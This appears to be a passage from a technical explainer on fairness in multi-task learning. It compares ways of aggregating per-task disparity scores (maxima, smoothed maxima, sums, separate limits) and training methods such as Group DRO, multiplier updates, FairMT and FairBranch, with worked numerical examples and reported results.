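The worst task is fifteen times as unfair as the best in every row, but in the last row Φ gives them almost equal weight. Log-sum-exp has the same tendency, but the p-norm doesn't, because its shares depend only on the ratios between scores. A developer who prefers Φ can lower μ as the scores fall, or divide each score by its tolerance before combining them. When the scores are scaled this way and μ = 0.1, Φ can understate the worst task's score by at most 5 per cent of its tolerance, whatever the original units. The main text of *FairMT* gives no value for μ, so readers can't tell from it how close the experiments came to using a maximum or an average.

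Those experiments also provide little evidence about how this aggregator compares with others. In one test on two tasks, predicting a facial muscle movement and a numerical rating of emotional arousal, Hu and colleagues added their aggregated constraint to existing training methods, and both accuracy and fairness improved. That test only compared training with and without the constraint. The baseline described earlier, which uses an average disparity, differs from the full method in several other ways, so it doesn't isolate the aggregator's effect.

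### Log-sum-exp or Φ

*A Smoother Way to Train Structured Prediction Models* (2019) gives the formulas for both smoothed maxima, log-sum-exp and the squared-norm version. At the same μ, the error of log-sum-exp can reach μ ln T for T tasks, while the error of the squared-norm version is at most μ/2 for any number of tasks. With 29 tasks, these bounds are about 3.4μ and 0.5μ. The squared-norm version can also give a task exactly zero weight, which log-sum-exp never does.

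Log-sum-exp has a smoother gradient than Φ, whose weights change slope abruptly when a task enters or leaves the set with positive weight. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) shows that, by one standard measure of smoothness, log-sum-exp is close to the best possible approximation of a maximum. Log-sum-exp is also more cautious, because it overstates the worst score while Φ understates it. For a handful of tasks and a small μ, the choice between the two functions probably matters less than the value of μ.

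Neither version is sure to train well. *ParetoSlider* (2026) trains a diffusion model to follow several rewards at once. In one test, it replaced the weighted sum of losses with a weighted log-sum-exp, which is a smoothed maximum, and left the rest unchanged. It reports that concentrating on the largest loss seemed to interact poorly with the rest of the method. The setting is far from group fairness, but the result is a reason to test a smoothed maximum against a weighted sum before relying on it.

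### Separate limits

"The largest score is at most ε" and "every score is at most ε" are the same requirement. Writing it as separate limits gives each task its own multiplier:

Σ c_t L_t + Σ η_t (ψ_t − δ_t).

The tolerances δ_t can differ between tasks, and a maximum of the scaled scores ψ_t/δ_t also allows this. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) describes this kind of weighted maximum for losses, called Tchebycheff scalarization.

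The multipliers make clear what was wrong with the summed budget. In the earlier cost example, tasks A and B both start with a gap of 0.20, and closing the gap is five times as costly on B. A summed budget of 0.22 left gaps of 0.05 and 0.17. Separate limits of 0.11 add up to the same total and require multipliers of

1 × (0.20 − 0.11) = 0.09 for A and 5 × (0.20 − 0.11) = 0.45 for B.

A penalty of 0.09 ψ_A + 0.45 ψ_B, with the weights fixed from the start, gives the same gaps of 0.11. Giving every task the same weight causes the problem, and separate limits let training find the unequal weights.

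A strict maximum leads to the same solution less directly. Both tasks end with a gap of 0.11, tied for worst, but the maximum penalizes only one task at a time. To keep both gaps there, training would have to penalize B's gap in about five steps out of six.

A smoothed maximum cannot reach this solution exactly. When two scores are equal, Φ gives them equal weights, but task B needs five times the weight of task A. Task B gets more weight only when its score is higher, so it has to stay less fair than task A. With μ = 0.1 and the same total of 0.22, the gaps settle at 0.086 on A and 0.134 on B, between the results of the summed budget and the separate limits. With μ = 0.01, they are 0.107 and 0.113. The task that needs more weight always keeps the larger gap, though the difference shrinks as μ decreases.

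Separate limits also help with diagnosis. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no available model can meet its constraint, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. With one multiplier per task, the developer can see which limit is the problem, whereas a single multiplier on Φ would show only that some limit can't be met. The drawback is that there may be dozens of multipliers, each updated from a noisy estimate of one task's disparity.

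### When no choice of weights works

The cost example is convex, so suitable weights exist. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) states the corresponding result for losses, which is that no algorithm can do better on a convex problem than a weighted sum with well-chosen weights. For neural networks, suitable weights may not exist, as in the earlier cosine example.

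Suppose a developer can choose among three equally accurate models with two tasks.

| Model | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three are Pareto optimal. Under any weights that add up to 1, the balanced model has a weighted sum of 0.12, while the weighted sums of the other two average 0.11, so at least one of them is 0.11 or less. No choice of weights therefore selects the balanced model. A limit of 0.12 on each task does select it, as does the maximum. Φ also ranks it first for any μ below 0.81. Above 0.81, Φ is so close to an average that it gives the same result as the sum.

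Ramirez and colleagues explain that, in general, fixed weights can reach only the parts of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the curve. The balanced model lies on a part that bulges above the string. A constraint can reach any Pareto-optimal point, although training with multipliers may need extra care to converge there.

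*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023; not the Hu of *FairMT*) shows that this happens even in very simple multi-task models. The networks it studies have a single shared layer, one head per task and no non-linear steps. When the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks must share its limited capacity, and the achievable losses form several curved surfaces. In an example with three tasks and one shared unit, the solution that balances the tasks lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet, and no weighted sum can reach it. With at least as many shared units as tasks, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, so the problem disappears.

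That exception helps less with fairness than with accuracy. The result concerns prediction losses. A wide encoder can let two tasks be accurate together, but it doesn't remove a conflict between accuracy and equal treatment within one task, such as the one that arises under demographic parity when the groups' true rates differ.

Another option is to choose at random between models, and Hu, Xian and colleagues propose a method of this kind. If a system used the first model in the table for a random half of cases and the second for the rest, each group's rates would be the average of its rates under the two models. The gap on each task would be at most 0.11, which is lower than the balanced model's. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) proves that its methods for training with m constraints need a mixture of no more than m + 1 models. But two identical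 patients could get different predictions by chance, which a hospital may find harder to defend than a slightly larger gap.

### A maximum over tasks in reinforcement learning

*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts a maximum over tasks into its fairness constraint. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions, and its return is the total reward it is expected to collect. Each task has its own reward function, and each group has its own policy and environment. The gap on a task is the absolute difference between two groups' returns. Training maximises the total return over all groups and tasks while keeping the largest gap over tasks at or below ε for every pair of groups.

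The method comes with a proof for small problems that, with a probability the developer chooses in advance, no policy used during training breaks the limit on any task. It estimates each gap pessimistically, taking a high estimate of one group's return and a low estimate of the other's, and uses only policies that meet every limit under these estimates. It also needs a starting policy that meets the limits by a margin.

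The test of this version used a small simulated river with two groups and two similar tasks, both of which reward swimming to the right. A baseline that constrained fairness only on the first task clearly broke the fairness limit on the second, so constraining fairness on one task does not guarantee it on a similar one.

For larger problems, Song and colleagues rewrite the maximum as separate inequalities, each with its own multiplier. The absolute value turns each gap into two inequalities, so with two groups and two tasks, each update to a group's policy involves four inequalities. This version is an approximation that the guarantee does not cover. The groups in the tests are simulated robots with different bodies or physical conditions, and the tasks are running forwards and backwards. The baseline alternates between the two tasks during training, constraining one at a time. The table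 gives the larger of the two tasks' fairness violations, in units of return, with standard errors.

| Groups | Alternating constraint | All limits at once | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid | 406 ± 16 | 336 ± 13 | 17% |
| Hopper and Humanoid | 469 ± 33 | 238 ± 30 | 49% |
| Hopper and HalfCheetah with high gravity | 856 ± 114 | 589 ± 81 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah, normal and with high gravity | 310 ± 72 | 219 ± 48 | 29% |
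| HalfCheetah, normal and with big feet | 392 ± 44 | 166 ± 30 | 58% |
| Hopper and HalfCheetah with high friction | 805 ± 105 | 488 ± 78 | 39% |

The worst violation fell in all six comparisons. In the fourth row the difference is about the size of its standard error, so that result alone is weak evidence, but most of the others are clearer. The experiment supports constraining all tasks together instead of alternating between them. Song and colleagues did not test a summed constraint, so the results don't show whether the maximum works better than a sum. The groups also have separate policies, so the experiment does not cover the conflicts that arise when all groups and tasks share one encoder.

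### Choosing an aggregator

This choice, like the earlier one between a constraint and a penalty, depends mostly on whether the developer has a firm limit for each task or only prefers smaller gaps.

| Situation | Suitable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each task has a limit that it must meet | Separate limits | One multiplier per task, each following a noisy estimate |
| One number must certify every task | Maximum of ψ_t/δ_t | Training pushes on one task at a time |
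| Several tasks are close to being the worst, and the pressure jumps between them | Φ or log-sum-exp, with μ small relative to the tolerance | The limit needs a correction of μ/2 for Φ or up to μ ln T for log-sum-exp |
| A few tasks cannot improve any further | Average of the worst k | One task can reach k times the tolerance |
| There is no firm limit, but large gaps should count for more at any scale | p-norm with p of 4 or more | The value is hard to explain to people outside the project |
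| Gaps of equal size do equal harm on every task, and harms add up | Sum | One task can use the whole budget |

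## Training against the worst task

The aggregator determines which models a developer would accept, but training still has to produce one of them. A strict maximum makes this hard because it penalizes only the task that currently looks worst. That task can change between steps, often by chance, because the scores are computed on small batches.

### Switching and noise

Suppose tasks A and B share an encoder and have scores of 0.21 and 0.20. A full training step on one task lowers that task's score by 0.04 and, through the encoder, raises the other's by 0.03. The table compares a strict maximum with the smoothed maximum Φ from the previous section, using μ = 0.1.

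| Step | Strict maximum: A, B | Smoothed maximum: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.210, 0.200 | 0.210, 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.170, 0.230 | 0.202, 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.200, 0.190 | 0.195, 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.160, 0.220 | 0.190, 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.190, 0.180 | 0.185, 0.185 |

Training against the strict maximum lowers the larger score from 0.21 to 0.19 in four steps, but a developer who stopped after one or three steps would have a less fair model than at the start.

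The smoothed maximum divides each step between the tasks. Its first weights are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, so A's score changes by 0.55 × (−0.04) + 0.45 × 0.03 = −0.0085. Each step multiplies the difference between the two scores by 1 − 0.07/μ, where 0.07 is the sum of the two effects. With μ = 0.1 the factor is 0.3, and the difference soon disappears. Below μ = 0.035 the factor is less than −1, and the switching returns. A small μ keeps Φ close to the worst score but requires smaller training steps.

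Noise makes the maximum switch between tasks even when the tasks don't interfere. Suppose 28 tasks have a true gap of 0.05 and one has a gap of 0.10, and each batch estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The maximum picks the task with the largest true gap in only about 38 per cent of batches. In the rest, it picks one of the others roughly at random, so it behaves much like a sum. Even that precision requires about 350 real positives per group in every batch if the true positive rates are near 0.8.

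Averaging the estimates over ten batches would raise the 38 per cent to more than 99, as long as the model changes little over those batches. The gap should be computed from each group's average rate, because averaging the gaps themselves would not remove their upward bias.

### Multiplicative weights and Group DRO

Another remedy is to give each task a weight that changes gradually. The best-known method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which aims to minimise the largest average loss of any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed its training algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each iteration, was unstable in some settings.

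The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the full procedure. Each step draws a group g at random and an example from that group, and computes the example's loss ℓ. It then multiplies the group's weight q_g by exp(κℓ), where κ is a step size, and divides all the weights by their sum. Finally, it updates the model's parameters with

θ ← θ − ρ q_g ∇ℓ,

where ρ is the learning rate. To use the same rule for tasks, a developer can replace the losses with disparity scores:

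w_t ← w_t exp(κψ_t) / Σ_s w_s exp(κψ_s).

The weighted sum Σ w_t ψ_t then serves as the fairness penalty alongside the prediction loss.

With κ = 1 and constant scores of 0.30 and 0.10, two tasks that start with equal weights have weights of 0.88 and 0.12 after ten steps. If a single batch overstates one task's score by 0.20, that task's weight only rises from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas under a strict maximum the same error could move all the weight from one task to the other. The weights depend on the sum of all past scores, so random errors largely cancel.

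This memory also lets the method find unequal weights for tasks with equal scores, which Φ can't do. In the earlier cost example, the weights can settle at 1/6 for task A and 5/6 for task B, which keeps both gaps at 0.11. But the method reacts slowly, because a task that was the worst for 1,000 steps keeps a higher weight than the others until they have been worse by as much for about as long.

The derivation in *FAST-CAD* (2025), a paper on fair stroke diagnosis, suggests a step size of √(ln G / T) for G groups and T steps. For 29 tasks and 10,000 steps, this gives κ = 0.018. If one task's score stays 0.20 above another's, its weight relative to the other task's then grows by a factor of 2.7 in about 270 steps.

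Sagawa and colleagues prove that in convex problems the error of their algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. The proof applies to the average of all the models visited during training, not the last one. Their bound also grows in proportion to the number of groups, m. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) proves a bound that grows roughly with √m for a method that also uses one example per step. For 29 groups, ignoring constants, the newer bound guarantees the same error in 1/29 as many steps. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) extends this kind of training to the average of the worst k groups.

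### Why large networks need regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues' main experimental finding is that reweighting alone may achieve nothing in a large network. On CelebA, they trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair, with four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group had 56 images. The table gives accuracy on new images for the worst-served group.

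| Training | CelebA, ordinary loss | CelebA, Group DRO | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 25.0% | 88.3% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under standard settings, both kinds of training fitted almost every training image in every group. No group had a high training loss, so Group DRO had little to correct, although it still helped on Waterbirds. Zietlow and colleagues later gave the same explanation for why fairness penalties failed on images.

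Regularisation keeps the network from fitting all the training data. Ordinary training then loses accuracy on the rare group, which is why its figures get worse down the table, while Group DRO loses some accuracy on other groups. On a language task, the stronger parameter penalty didn't help, but with early stopping the worst group's accuracy was 77.7 per cent under Group DRO, compared with 66.0 per cent under ordinary training.

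Disparity scores on memorised images are close to zero for the same reason, so no aggregator can use them to identify the worst task. The developer therefore has to regularise the network and choose when to stop training based on the worst task's disparity on validation data.

Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. A network tends to do worse on new examples from groups with few training examples, so this term gives small groups more weight. It raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds, but by only 1.1 points on CelebA.

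Fixed weights did less well than Group DRO. Sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.3 per cent on CelebA, compared with 88.9 for Group DRO when both methods were tuned. On the language task, equal sampling gave 64.8 per cent, slightly worse than ordinary training. Group DRO also worked with imprecise groups. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced "Male" with "Wearing Lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups, accuracy for the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9 per cent.

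Later work has applied the idea to tasks and varied the method:

- Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, choose the task weights by anticipating how training on one task will affect the others. On image classification and multilingual language modelling, this gave a better balance of average and worst-task accuracy than several strong baselines. They did not study gaps between groups of people.
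- *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for error in the data of each group. Before it updates the group weights, it shifts every training example in a direction that raises the loss.
- Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Supervised Objectives can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, add training objectives that need no labels and regularise the shared representation. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy was up to about 4 per cent higher on average than with ordinary training, and the method competed well with distributionally robust ones.

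### Multipliers that follow the violation

Group DRO always puts its full weight somewhere, even when every task is already fair enough. Multipliers avoid this because they depend on how far each task is from its limit:

η_t ← [η_t + κ(ψ_t − δ_t)]₊.

A multiplier starts at zero, rises while its task exceeds the tolerance δ_t, and falls back towards zero once the task is below it.

In the cost example, multipliers η_A and η_B give gaps of ψ_A = 0.20 − η_A and ψ_B = 0.20 − η_B/5. Suppose both tolerances are 0.11, κ is 0.5, and the model adjusts fully between updates.

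| Updates | η_A | Gap on A | η_B | Gap on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.155 | 0.045 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.184 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.293 | 0.141 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.431 | 0.114 |

The multipliers approach 0.09 and 0.45, the weights that the previous section calculated from the costs, although training doesn't need those costs as inputs. But the task with the higher cost takes much longer to reach its limit, and a larger κ doesn't always fix this. At κ = 2.5, task B would converge quickly, but task A would alternate between too large and too small a penalty.

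Ramirez and colleagues use this kind of update to argue against fixed penalties, which are the special case κ = 0, where the multiplier stays at its starting value. In one example they cite, finding a penalty weight that removed half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. A poor penalty weight also changes the problem being solved, while a poor κ makes the solution less accurate. The updates add little to the running time, 5.2 per cent in one experiment and 1.6 per cent in another.

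They also argue that a tolerance provides more accountability than a penalty weight. Lowering a weight from 3 to 2 looks like routine tuning, even if it lets a gap double, whereas raising a tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 openly relaxes the requirement.

The multiplier can make training oscillate. It grows while the gap is too large and is still high when the gap reaches its limit, so the gap falls below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and the cycle can repeat. On the cosine example from the first section, the plain update never converges. Ramirez and colleagues fix this with a proportional–integral (PI) controller from control engineering, which responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. It found the right solution at every limit they tested, but it adds another setting to tune. Song and colleagues, who give each constraint its own multiplier, also cap the multipliers.

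Batch bias is more troublesome because it accumulates. Suppose two groups both have a true positive rate of 0.8, so the true gap is zero, and each batch contains 20 positives from each group. The measured gap still averages about 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.05, the multiplier would keep growing even though the task is fair. Averaging the rates before computing the gap largely removes this bias. Another option is to update the multipliers less often, using a larger sample.

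Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no standard method for training deep networks under constraints, and built a benchmark from US census data to compare candidate methods (*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*).

### FairMT's training loop

Hu and colleagues combine a smoothed maximum with a single multiplier. Each training step measures the disparity scores on a batch and then computes the task weights w for Φ. Sorting the scores would give these weights exactly, as in the previous section, but Hu and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method. It repeatedly finds the task with the largest ψ_t − μw_t and moves the weights part of the way towards putting all the weight on that task.

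For scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 with μ = 0.3, the exact weights are 0.833, 0.167 and 0. Starting from equal weights, the method moves 80 per cent of the way towards putting all the weight on the first task, which gives 0.867, 0.067 and 0.067. It then moves 8 per cent of the way towards putting all the weight on the second task, which gives 0.796, 0.143 and 0.061. Further steps bring the weights closer to the exact values.

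Hu and colleagues choose Frank–Wolfe because repeated exact projections can be slow and may make zero weights nonzero. Neither reason seems strong here. Sorting 29 scores for a projection takes almost no time compared with running the network. When Frank–Wolfe starts from equal weights, as they suggest, a task's weight normally shrinks without reaching exactly zero.

The next step chooses a second set of weights, α_t, for the prediction losses. These are also non-negative and add up to 1. They minimise the length of the combined gradient in the encoder,

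‖Σ α_t ∇L_t + η∇Φ‖².

Without the fairness term, this is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds a direction that lowers every task's loss at once, if one exists. Suppose the encoder has two parameters and the loss gradients of two tasks are (3, 0) and (0, 1). MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of these gradients, which has weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and equals (0.3, 0.9). A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate.

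Adding fairness can give more weight to the task that conflicts with it, because minimising the length favours tasks whose gradients cancel the fairness gradient. If η∇Φ is (−1, 0), reducing the disparity requires the opposite change to reducing the first task's loss. The shortest combination now has weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and equals (0.2, 0.6). A step against it still lowers both losses but raises the disparity. The multiplier then has to keep growing, and in this example the disparity starts to fall only when the fairness gradient is more than three times as large.

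With these weights, the model takes a gradient step:

θ_s ← θ_s − ρ(Σ α_t ∇L_t + η∇Φ) for the encoder, and

θ_t ← θ_t − ρ(∇L_t + η∇Φ) for each task head.

The optimality conditions that Hu and colleagues derive include α_t, but the update for the heads leaves it out. With 29 tasks, the average α_t is 1/29, so the prediction loss has, on average, 29 times as much weight relative to fairness in a head's update as in the encoder's. This is surprising because one of the method's stated aims is to keep the heads from absorbing bias.

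Finally, the multiplier changes by the size of the violation:

η ← [η + κ(Φ − ε)]₊.

Hu and colleagues present the whole loop as a way to solve a min–max problem, in which the model parameters and α minimise

Σ α_t L_t + η(Φ − ε)

while η maximises it. Read literally, this formula would put all the prediction weight on the easiest task. If two tasks have losses of 0.20 and 0.60, the choice of α that minimises Σ α_t L_t is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the harder task would get no training on its predictions. The algorithm avoids this because it chooses α from the gradients, not from the losses. It therefore doesn't solve the problem in the formula, and results about the formula's solutions don't automatically apply to it.

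### The head-aware approximation

Computing α exactly requires a separate encoder gradient for every task, which means 29 backward passes for 29 tasks and one more for fairness. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues approximate each task's gradient by u_t W_t. W_t is the weight vector in the last layer of the task's head, and u_t is the average sensitivity of the loss to the head's raw output. The problem then needs only a table of inner products between tasks,

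K_ij = u_i u_j (W_i · W_j),

and a vector that represents the fairness gradient in the same terms. For 29 tasks the table has 841 entries. Each iteration of the solver costs on the order of T² operations, which is negligible next to a backward pass through the network.

The approximation loses information when it averages the sensitivities. For a yes-or-no task with the usual log loss, the sensitivity on one example is p − y, the predicted probability minus the label. If the model predicts 0.6 for a positive example and 0.4 for a negative one, the sensitivities are −0.4 and 0.4, which average to zero even though both predictions could improve. With the formula as written, u_t is close to zero for any task whose average prediction matches the share of positives, however large its true gradient. Replacing MGDA's own approximation with this one still improved both accuracy and fairness in the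 earlier test on a facial muscle movement and emotional arousal. This is limited support for a method meant for many tasks, because the test had only two.

### Conflicting fairness gradients

Even well-chosen task weights can't remove conflicts in the encoder, which arise when the inner product of two tasks' fairness gradients is negative. *FairBranch* corrects such a pair by removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

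g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

and likewise for g₂. Suppose g₁ is (2, 0) and g₂ is (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum is (1.5, 0.5), and a step against it would raise the second task's fairness loss. The corrected gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 0.5), which add up to (1, 1.5), and a step against this sum lowers both losses. The correction needs room to work, though. In the earlier example with one shared parameter, the gradients were 0.3 and −0.1, and the correction would reduce both to zero.

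Each task has a prediction gradient and a fairness gradient, so T tasks have T(2T − 1) pairs of gradients that can conflict at every shared layer. That is 561 pairs for 17 tasks and 1,653 for 29. *FairBranch* reduces this number by splitting the network into branches. Starting at the top, it pairs tasks whose parameters are similar and gives each pair its own copy of the layer below, then repeats this further down. It corrects fairness conflicts only inside these branches.

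The method also sets a task's fairness weight to zero whenever its own prediction and fairness gradients conflict, so training reduces a task's fairness gap only when doing so doesn't immediately raise that task's prediction loss. For a task like B, where closing the gap raises prediction loss, this could switch off fairness training before the gap has closed.

On CelebA with 17 tasks, correcting only the conflicts between prediction gradients left the true positive gap 0.007 wider on average than in separate networks, while *FairBranch* narrowed it slightly. But late in training, fairness conflicts remained more common and more severe than accuracy conflicts, which may be why some tasks still became less fair.

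Roy and Ntoutsi's L2T-FMT trains each task on either its prediction loss or its fairness loss at any one time. A second network, the teacher, learns to choose the loss for each task. Its reward is the smaller of the relative improvements in accuracy and fairness, each measured against the best value so far, so it is positive only when both improve. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82 but the unfairness score rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the reward is min(0.025, −0.025) = −0.025. A separate procedure, GradNorm, raises the weight of tasks that are learning slowly.

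Training against the worst task removes the fairness weights λ_t, leaving T weights instead of 2T, and training sets those automatically. The fairness loss adds the worse-served group's loss among positives to the worse-served group's loss among negatives, so training can't lower it just by making the better-served group worse off.

Roy and Ntoutsi report that L2T-FMT improves fairness by 12 to 19 per cent. The figures below are average ratios of a model's unfairness to that of separate models trained for both accuracy and fairness, so lower is better.

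| Data | Tasks | No fairness treatment | MTA-F | Greedy variant | L2T-FMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 5 | 2.38 | 3.52 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| CelebA, gender | 17 | 2.72 | 2.29 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| CelebA, age | 31 | 2.61 | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.52 |

The 12 to 19 per cent improvement is over Roy and Ntoutsi's own greedy variant, which always trains on the larger of the two losses. The improvement over MTA-F, the earlier method by Wang and colleagues, is 15 to 66 per cent. Every ratio for L2T-FMT is above 1, so on average its tasks were still less fair than with separate models.

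Neither method limits unfairness on the worst task. In the CelebA experiment with age groups, the teacher selected the prediction loss for at least seven epochs in a row on nine of the 31 tasks, regardless of their rank in unfairness. A developer who needs a guarantee for each task can combine gradient correction with separate multipliers, but the fairness term then needs to stay on when it conflicts with accuracy.

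### Symptoms in the training logs

To diagnose these problems, the developer should log each task's score, weight or multiplier, along with every group's rates, because one combined disparity figure would not show most of the patterns below.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The worst task changes at almost every step, but the running averages barely move | Batch noise | Average the group rates over more batches |
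| Two tasks take turns as the worst, and one rises whenever the other falls | Conflicting fairness gradients, or steps that are too large | Check the sign of their inner product, then reduce the step size or give the tasks separate branches |
| A multiplier never stops growing | A limit that no available model can meet, or a biased batch estimate | Measure the gap on a large sample; if it is below the limit, the estimate is at fault |
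| A gap and its multiplier rise and fall in slow waves | A multiplier that reacts too late | Reduce κ or add PI control |
| Training gaps are close to zero, but validation gaps are large | Overfitting | Regularise more strongly or stop earlier |
| A task's score is exactly zero in many batches | No examples from one of the groups | Change the sampling, and record the score as unknown |
| The gap shrinks while the best-served group's rate falls | Levelling down | Treat the reference rate as a constant, or set a minimum rate for each group |
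| Φ gives all tasks similar weights although their scores differ severalfold | μ is too large for the current scores | Reduce μ, and the step size with it |
| One task holds nearly all the weight for thousands of steps without improving | A gap that this model or dataset can't close | Use the average of the worst k tasks, or collect better data for that task |
| One task's predictions stop improving while its α_t is close to zero | The minimum-length rule is neglecting its loss in the encoder | Set a lower bound on α_t |

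## What worst-task aggregation costs in accuracy

A model that keeps every task within its limit is usually less accurate than one that meets a summed budget with the same total. In the earlier example, tasks A and B both start with a gap of 0.20, and closing the gap reduces accuracy five times as much on B as on A.

| Constraint | Gap on A | Gap on B | Accuracy lost on A | Accuracy lost on B | Total lost |
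|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed budget of 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01125 | 0.00225 | 0.0135 |
| Limit of 0.11 on each task | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00405 | 0.02025 | 0.0243 |
| Summed budget of 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.02000 | 0.02025 | 0.0403 |

Holding each gap at 0.11 lowers the two tasks' combined accuracy by 0.0108 more than limiting the sum of the gaps to 0.22, a difference of about one percentage point. Task B's accuracy loss grows ninefold, while task A becomes more accurate because it may keep a larger gap. If task B predicts sudden deterioration, the hospital gives up 1.8 points of accuracy on it to narrow its gap by six points.

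In the last row, a developer who wants no gap above 0.11 but can only set a summed budget must set it at 0.11. This removes the gap on A entirely and lowers accuracy by 0.0403. Separate limits therefore lose more accuracy than a model that leaves B unfair, but less than a summed budget strict enough to protect B.

### What sets the price

If all tasks start with the same gap, the price of equal limits relative to a summed budget with the same total is

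(average of c_t) × (average of 1/c_t).

In the example, the product is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, the ratio of 0.0243 to 0.0135. The product is 1 when all tasks have the same c_t, so equal limits then cause no extra loss of accuracy. With two tasks, it is 1.125 if one task's c_t is twice the other's, and about 5.5 if it is twenty times the other's.

Unequal starting gaps also increase the accuracy lost to worst-task aggregation. Let c be 1 for both tasks, with starting gaps of 0.10 on A and 0.30 on B. A limit of 0.11 on each task requires a reduction of 0.19 on B alone, which lowers accuracy by 0.018. The first reductions on any task lower accuracy the least, so a summed budget of 0.21, which allows the same total gap, takes 0.095 off each task and loses half as much accuracy, but leaves B with a gap of 0.205.

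These calculations treat the tasks as independent. With a shared encoder, closing one gap can raise or lower the accuracy lost in closing the other. We can model this by adding s·r_A·r_B to the total accuracy loss, where r_A and r_B are the reductions in the two gaps. If the original loss terms and starting gaps stay the same, the accuracy lost to worst-task aggregation changes as follows.

| Effect of closing one gap on the other | Summed budget of 0.22 | Limit of 0.11 on each | Extra cost |
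|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it cheaper to close (s = −1) | 0.0081 | 0.0162 | 0.0081 |
| None (s = 0) | 0.0135 | 0.0243 | 0.0108 |
| Makes it costlier to close (s = 1) | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 0.0162 |

In the last row, the summed budget leaves the gap on B at its original 0.20, and the whole reduction comes from A. Interference between tasks therefore increases the accuracy lost to a worst-task limit in the same cases where a summed budget does least to reduce the worst task's gap.

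A larger encoder may reduce the interference. Michel and colleagues trained small networks on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks of five classes each. The differences between their method and others shrank as they enlarged the network, and they conclude that the method helps mainly when the network is small for the number and difficulty of its tasks. However, a larger encoder won't help with tasks that are hard because the data lack the necessary information.

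### When the worst task cannot improve

The loss in accuracy has no upper limit if the worst task can't reach its tolerance. This can happen when its labels are too noisy, a group has too few examples, or the inputs describe one group less well than another. Under a strict maximum, the fairness penalty then stays on that task, and the gaps on other tasks can grow until one of them matches it.

Michel and colleagues built a geometric example of the same problem with prediction losses. The model chooses a point in a plane, and each task's loss is the squared distance from that point to the task's target. Most targets lie near (−1, 0), and one outlier lies at (1, 0). The model can't come closer than 1.25 to the outlier, so that task's loss is always at least 1.56.

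The points (−0.25, 0) and (0, 0.75) both reach this minimum. The loss for a target at (−1, 0) is 0.56 at the first point and 1.56 at the second. A maximum gives both points the same score, although the first is much better for most tasks. In the experiment, training on the largest loss got stuck once the outlier could not improve further.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state the general result in *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*. If some model has equal weighted scores on all tasks, and only one model minimizes the weighted maximum, then that minimizing model has equal weighted scores. If several models tie for the minimum, the chosen one may be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model is better on every task, but another may be better on some tasks and worse on none. The point (0, 0.75) is an example.

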